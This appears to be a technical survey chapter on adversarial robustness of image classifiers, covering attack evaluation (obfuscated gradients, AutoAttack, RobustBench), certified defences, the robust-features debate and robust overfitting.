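Gradient-based attacks need a gradient that points towards higher loss. A defence can remove this gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a network rounds its inputs to a few levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change that crosses a rounding threshold can still flip the label.

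*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and looked for it in nine defences from ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: some had steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. When computing gradients, Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no useful derivative with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

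The paper also lists signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness: a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, or an attack with no limit on the radius fails on some images.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. However, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, using only existing techniques. The defences came from leading conferences, and almost all had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks.

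Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences to withstand attack because it looked sound. It trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the network predicts. Targeting one wrong class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a setting where the detectors mistakenly reject 5% of clean images.

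Adversarial training became the main defence largely because it survived this process. After years as a standard target for new attacks, the public version of Mądry and colleagues' network has an accuracy under attack of 44.0%, only 3 points below the 2018 figure. According to Croce and colleagues, the best attack lowered its accuracy only 0.03 points further than the second best. When different attacks give such similar results, the upper bound is probably near the true value, though nobody has proved that it is.

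### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning for each defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it:

- PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the radius and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
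- The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The second loss deals with a simple way to hide gradients. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and nine other classes a score of 0. Its probability for the correct class is 94%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. If every score is 40 times larger, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1 and the computed gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide by a difference of scores. With $z_y$ the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores, the untargeted form of the loss is

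$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

and any common factor cancels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for 8. Four of their CIFAR-10 results, at a radius of 8/255 or very slightly less, show why one attack isn't enough (all figures are percentages):

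| Defence | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, second loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

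The level-set network has the scaling problem, so PGD on cross-entropy barely affects it. The k-winners network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input make its output jump, so gradients are of little use to an attacker and random search works best. The last network, trained so that its input gradients resemble natural images, has almost no robustness, but testing it with Square Attack alone would have given a score of 71%, close to the best any network has reached on this benchmark.

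### RobustBench's rules and the case of MeanSparse

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep that test meaningful, it excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Entrants must have a public paper and share the trained network, which the organisers then test. The organisers also accept results from outside attacks and list the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. A warning appears if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. This warning was prompted by the k-winners network, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when the organisers ran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts.

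A defence can pass all of these checks and still get a score that overstates its robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation before each activation function in networks that others had already trained adversarially. The operation replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself. The reasoning was that small variations around the average carry little information for the classifier, but an attacker can exploit them. The change raised the AutoAttack score of the leading CIFAR-10 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

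The operation is flat around the average, so it blocks the gradient there, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They tried an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the blocked values. On a small 18-layer network the gain shrank only slightly, with robust accuracy at 51.6% without MeanSparse and 53.6% with it at their usual setting. The organisers of RobustBench kept PGD but used the 2018 technique of substituting a smooth approximation for the flat operation when computing gradients. The large network's accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it was built from. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, against 71.07% for its base network. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps the large networks, but they don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds.

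### Purifying the input

Other defences clean the image before classifying it. They are hard to test because the cleaning step is often random, long or impossible to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues tested one that moves each image towards images with high probability under a generative model, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%. Tramèr and colleagues tested ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used during training was probably too weak to find the worst changes to the combined system.

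Diffusion purification, the current form of this idea, adds Gaussian noise to the input and then applies a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, before classification. RobustBench excludes it because the benchmark bans random components. Its first reported scores rivalled those of adversarial training, but they fell considerably once attackers averaged over the noise and computed gradients through the whole denoising process. A high AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence that a purifier is robust unless the attack did both.

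### Certified training with interval bounds

Certificates do not depend on the attacker's skill. The simplest method for $\ell_\infty$ limits is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take, starting from $x_i\pm\epsilon$ at the inputs. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, coordinate by coordinate, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the range after the ReLU. The image has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

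For a single linear score, interval arithmetic gives a range that extends $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ to either side of its centre, which is exactly the worst-case shift. Errors enter in later layers, and compound in deep networks, because the method treats the units as if they could reach their extremes independently. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both copy it, and the final margin is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The margin is always 0.1, so the network is robust. But interval arithmetic puts the margin between $-0.1$ and $0.3$, and cannot certify the network because that range includes negative values.

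Certified training therefore makes the bound part of the loss, so that training favours networks for which the bound is tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training as minimising an upper bound. Oddly, training works better with loose interval bounds than with tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise. But interval training on its own restricts the network heavily and costs a lot of clean accuracy. The best recent methods mix the two losses, in the simplest case as

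$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{interval}}.$$

The mixture is no longer a bound, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active and bounds each case separately, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

Certified networks are still much less accurate than uncertified ones. RobustBench lists one certified network from 2020, with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable. Its robust accuracy is thus known to within half a percentage point, but Mądry and colleagues' network scores much higher, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The leading uncertified network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack, largely because it is much bigger and was trained on far more data.

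De Palma's best new method trains the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it reaches 55.18% clean and 35.05% certified accuracy. The six variants in the same comparison all have certified accuracy between 34.9% and 35.2%. In six years, clean accuracy rose by 10 points and certified accuracy by only 3. Results are far better at the smaller radius of 2/255, with 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues train the certified network to imitate the robust network's output probabilities instead of its features, and report up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than feature imitation in a matched setup. De Palma notes that networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast their outputs can change, do better at 8/255 than these ReLU networks. He suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit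 at that radius.

Certified networks can also be used to check AutoAttack. On De Palma's network at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.40%, which is 1.35 points above certified accuracy, so AutoAttack overstates robust accuracy by at most that much. At 2/255 the gap is 6 points, which could come from weakness in either the attack or the verifier. The small gap at 8/255 is some evidence that AutoAttack is accurate, but a network that is easy to verify may also be easier to attack well.

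### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds and exact verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and return the class that any given base classifier chooses most often. Training with noise did little for the networks in earlier sections, but this method also adds noise at prediction time, and its guarantee applies to the majority vote.

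Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier picks the most common class under noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. Raising $p_A$ to 0.99 and lowering $p_B$ to 0.01 gives 1.16.

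The proof for two classes shows that, among all base classifiers with the same $p_A$ at $x$, a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ does worst when the input moves by $\delta$. Its probability of class A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example with $p_A=0.9$, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers it to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. Since this worst case is possible, nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

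In practice $p_A$ is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies agree. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. With $\sigma=0.25$, their ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. For a radius of 1, the best choice was $\sigma=0.5$, which gave 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy.

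These were the first certificates at that scale with a tight guarantee, but they are much weaker against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $R$ has radius $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a certificate for $R=0.5$ covers changes of up to 0.33/255 per value. That is about a twelfth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

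## What adversarial training changes in a network

Attacks and certificates measure how much a network can withstand, but they don't show what adversarial training changed to make it more robust. The most influential explanation is that this training changes which patterns in the data the network relies on.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, with $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after the worst permitted change to each input:

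$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. An attacker can therefore make its average correlation with the label negative.

Suppose an input has two values. Given the label $y$, the first has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. After scaling, their correlations with the label are 0.71 and 0.89, so the second value predicts the label better. An $\ell_2$ attacker with radius 0.3 can lower the first correlation to 0.49 or the second to $-0.45$. A network trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely mostly on the second value, while adversarial training has to make it rely on that value much less.

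### Two experiments

Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to find the features of photographs, since nobody can list them. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier, and they treated the inputs to that layer as the network's features.

Ilyas and colleagues began with a 50-layer network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. For each training image, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's features matched those of the first. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the second image, and so carry no information about the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, without any attack. As a control, they repeated the procedure with features from an ordinary network.

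| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, radius 0.25 | PGD accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training thus produced a partly robust network when only the data was changed. Its robustness also generalised poorly. In one version of the experiment, robust accuracy at radius 0.25 was 77.3% on the adjusted training images, 62.5% on test images adjusted in the same way, and 48.3% on the original test images.

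The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and used PGD to find a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then labelled the perturbed image as the target class. In one version the target was random, and in another it was always the next class in the list, so dogs were labelled "frog" and frogs were labelled "horse".

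These datasets look mislabelled to a person, but new networks trained on them classified many of the original test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, accuracy was 63.3% after training on random labels and 43.7% after training on shifted labels. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network did not have this effect. A new network trained on images with those perturbations and shifted labels classified only 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label.

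### From the experiments to the conclusion

The argument from the shifted-label experiment has four steps:

1. A perturbation of length 0.5 is too small to change robust features, so in a dog labelled "frog" they still indicate a dog.
2. A network that learned only these features would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong.
3. The new network scored far above chance, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also predict the classes of unaltered images.
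4. A small perturbation can add these patterns, so they are non-robust. PGD found them by attacking an ordinary network, so ordinary networks rely on them.

If PGD had exploited only quirks of one network's training, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on the test set. The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that those that learned more from the shifted-label images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

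The argument shows only that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns. The paper makes a broader headline claim, that vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, although a footnote allows for other causes.

### The Distill discussion

The online journal Distill invited researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no replications failed. Their objections were to the interpretation of the results.

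In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) challenged the first step for random labels. Random labelling leaves robust features uncorrelated with the labels, so even a slight change in those features towards the target class gives a network a robust signal to learn. A linear model restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label images, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted-label images. The shifted-label experiment is therefore much better evidence for that step, even though its accuracy is lower.

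Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images aren't perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace concluded that this result and the earlier one with perturbed images are both a kind of distillation, in which a new network recovers what an old one has learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this agrees with their view, because the old network can only pass on useful features if it has them. Wallace's mislabelled images may also resemble the class they were assigned, as when a horse on a green background is labelled "frog". Such resemblance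 can't explain the shifted-label result, because those labels were assigned without regard to what the images look like.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The attack pushes one network's prediction towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten separately trained networks correct. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, it fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a fresh network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples, the new network classified 2.5% of test images correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label.

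Nakkiran also found that a network can be vulnerable in a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from $-1$ to 1, and a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When an 18-layer network had been trained until it fitted almost every label, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on nearly all test images. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

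Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place. They also argued that networks rely more on fragile features than on robust ones, citing their shifted-label network, which gave the correct class more often than the shifted one (43.7% against 16.2%). This seems to depend on the setup. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of test images and the shifted class for 40.4%.

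Nakkiran called the definition of non-robust features vacuous because every data distribution has features that meet it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture correlates with the label through its robust part, and an attacker can flip it through its useless part, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its predictive part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures, but pointed out that they could not produce the shifted-label result, because PGD would change only the useless part and leave the robust part paired with the wrong label.

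### Later tests

If fragile patterns are real features of images, we might expect other ways of learning from images to use them too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They trained a linear classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across methods was 0.31 for images matched to an ordinary network and 0.79 for images matched to a robust one. On TinyImageNet, images matched to an ordinary network gave a ratio of 0.65 with supervised learning but 0.14 with a diffusion model.

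Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This means the features are less widely useful, but it doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features predict labels. It also limits the explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models, because they transferred well between supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods.

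The evidence from the experiment with adjusted images has weakened more. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and found 42.2% accuracy against targeted PGD at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, the radius that most papers use. Adversarial training on the original images gave 83.2% and 61.6% under the same attacks.

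Crawford and colleagues asked whether bugs of Nakkiran's sort caused the shortfall. They trained four more networks with the same design and training method as the attacked one, and measured how much each adversarial example changed the four networks' average prediction. They counted an example as a bug if it shifted this prediction by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the network trained on adjusted images were bugs, so most of the attacks exploited features that the other networks shared. Crawford and colleagues then built a new set of adjusted images from this network, and the images looked like those built from ordinary networks. Fragile features had returned, although the procedure was supposed to remove them.

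One explanation is that robust and non-robust features overlap. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur inside larger, recognisable ones. An image that contains a robust pattern will then usually contain these small patterns too, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use them. The theory of feature purification formalises a related idea.

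The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggests. Ordinary networks use small patterns that help them classify new images, and standard PGD attacks exploit those patterns. Several groups have reproduced the shifted-label result. But some adversarial examples exploit defects of a single network, there is no agreed definition that separates robust from non-robust features, and changing the data alone has not replaced adversarial training.

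### Superposition

A more recent explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Because these directions overlap, changing one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. They consider superposition at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one.

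Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that it does so by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi trained a small model to compress 100 input values into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Thirty values of up to 6 represented robust features, and seventy values of at most 0.2 represented non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the seventy non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested.

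The setup makes this outcome likely. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length. By the stated settings, that radius is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. The model also reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them. The result shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by dropping features, but this remains untested in image networks.

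### Gradients that follow shapes

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image shows which pixels the network is most sensitive to. In an ordinary network it usually looks like noise, whereas in an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the edges and outlines of objects.

Ilyas and colleagues derived a similar effect for two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared diagonal covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each input value. The ordinary classifier has its gradient along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives extra weight to values with little noise. Training against an $\ell_2$ attacker learns the same means but replaces the covariance with

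$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is large when the attacker's radius is small.

In the earlier example, $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient points along $(1,\,20)$, at 76 degrees to the line between the class means. With $\lambda=10$, the learned variances become 1.19 and 0.137, so robust training treats the second value as far noisier than it is. The angle between the gradient and that line falls to 49 degrees. The theorem guarantees better alignment only for the worst choice of class means, and the analysis slightly simplifies the attacker's problem. The result suggests why a deep network's gradients might follow visible shapes, but it does not prove this for deep networks.

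### A flatter loss and more distant boundaries

Adversarial training also changes the loss around each input. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points, it reached much lower losses on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They also reported that training with a direct penalty on curvature gave comparable robustness, which suggests that the lower curvature helps cause the robustness.

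Flatness differs from distance to the decision boundary, though. Crawford and colleagues compared adversarial training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the network's weights during training instead of its inputs. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. Among the attacks that still succeeded, the share that barely affected the other networks fell from 64% to 28%, so the method seems to protect mainly against bugs.

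To measure the distance to the boundary along shared features, Crawford and colleagues computed attacks on the group of similar networks and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled the network under test. Its average $\ell_2$ length was 0.38 for both ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation, but 1.61 for adversarial training. In $\ell_\infty$ norm, adversarial training raised the average from about 3/255 to 13/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the increase was smaller, from about 5/255 to 11/255. Adversarial training also protects against bugs at small radii, but unlike sharpness-aware minimisation it makes shared features much harder to manipulate.

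### The need for capacity

A decision boundary that stays outside the norm ball around every training example may need a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes. For example, a straight line can separate two sets of points and still cut through the norm balls around them. Mądry and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial training might need larger networks, and tested the idea by varying network size.

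On MNIST, they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and doubled its size repeatedly. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to classify the digits under attack. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

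| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ten times as wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points with ordinary training and by 7.9 points with PGD training, so adversarial training benefited more from the extra capacity. Robust test accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. These results suggest that adversarial training needs capacity, but a much wider network can still be far from robust on new images.

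Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, also observed more complex decision boundaries after adversarial training. They suspect that some of this complexity is avoidable and comes from poor internal representations, since the choice of representation greatly affects robustness in their toy examples. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) likewise attributes part of the loss in clean accuracy to features that adversarial training has difficulty learning. Ordinary training may help, as Wang and colleagues suggest that their initial phase of it works by giving the network useful features before the attacks begin.

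### Transfer to new tasks

Practitioners often reuse a network trained on ImageNet for another task, either by training a new linear classifier on its existing features or by continuing to train all its weights. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Adversarial training lowers that accuracy, so one might expect it to make transfer worse.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarial training often helps a network transfer to new tasks. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of various radii on twelve image classification datasets. Robust networks often had higher clean accuracy on the new task, and the gains were clearer when the features stayed fixed. The best radius differed between datasets. Among networks trained with the same radius, those with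 higher ImageNet accuracy tended to transfer better. Robustness and ImageNet accuracy therefore seem to contribute separately to transfer, and if the radius is too large, the loss of ImageNet accuracy can outweigh the benefit of robustness.

Robust features also help with style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of another by matching network features. Style transfer works well with VGG, an older network, but usually fails with ordinary residual networks. In the Distill discussion, Reiichiro Nakano got it to work with an adversarially trained residual network. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small perturbation could move each layer's output, relative to the typical distance between outputs for different images. The early layers of VGG were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained network, and style transfer with a single layer worked better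 when that layer was more robust. With the adversarially trained network, even the last layer gave usable results.

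## Robust overfitting and the gap between training and test

Features learned through adversarial training often work well on new tasks, but the robustness generalises poorly to new images from the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, the network of Schmidt and colleagues had a robust accuracy over 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. With later recipes, the gap was about 20 points. Part of the gap between training and test appears only late in training, when robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

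### A gap, a decline and ordinary overfitting

The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images at one point in training. Robust overfitting is a decline in robust test accuracy as training continues. In ordinary deep learning, the gap between training and test accuracy is usually small and test accuracy doesn't usually decline, so longer training tends to help.

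Researchers often use "robust overfitting" and "the gap between training and test robustness" loosely. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, call a large gap robust overfitting, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) treats a smaller gap as a sign that robust overfitting has decreased. *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes them. The distinction matters because a method can shrink the gap without making a network more robust on new images.

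Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, provide a clear example. They replaced the ReLU in an 18-layer network with SiLU, a smooth function that bends less sharply, and trained against ten-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset and activation | Training set, end of training | Test set, end of training | Test set, best checkpoint |
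|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SiLU cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7, but only because the network fitted the training images less well. Robust test accuracy didn't improve. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SiLU prevented most of the late decline in robust test accuracy, so the final network was better, but the best checkpoint was no better than with ReLU.

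Robust accuracy can be lower on test data than on training data even if test accuracy never declines during training. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that achieving robust accuracy on new data can require a far larger network than achieving it on the training set.

### The decline after the learning rate drops

Rice, Wong and Kolter identified and named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network, training for 200 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at each of epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling.

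They found the same pattern on four datasets and under two norms. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end, with the change in clean test accuracy between the two:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best | End | Fall | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | +0.2 |
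| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | −2.4 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | −13.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | −23.1 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so monitoring clean accuracy would not have revealed the drop. The ImageNet rows are harder to interpret because Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, the results were noisy, and clean accuracy collapsed too. They also give the $\ell_2$ radius inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3.

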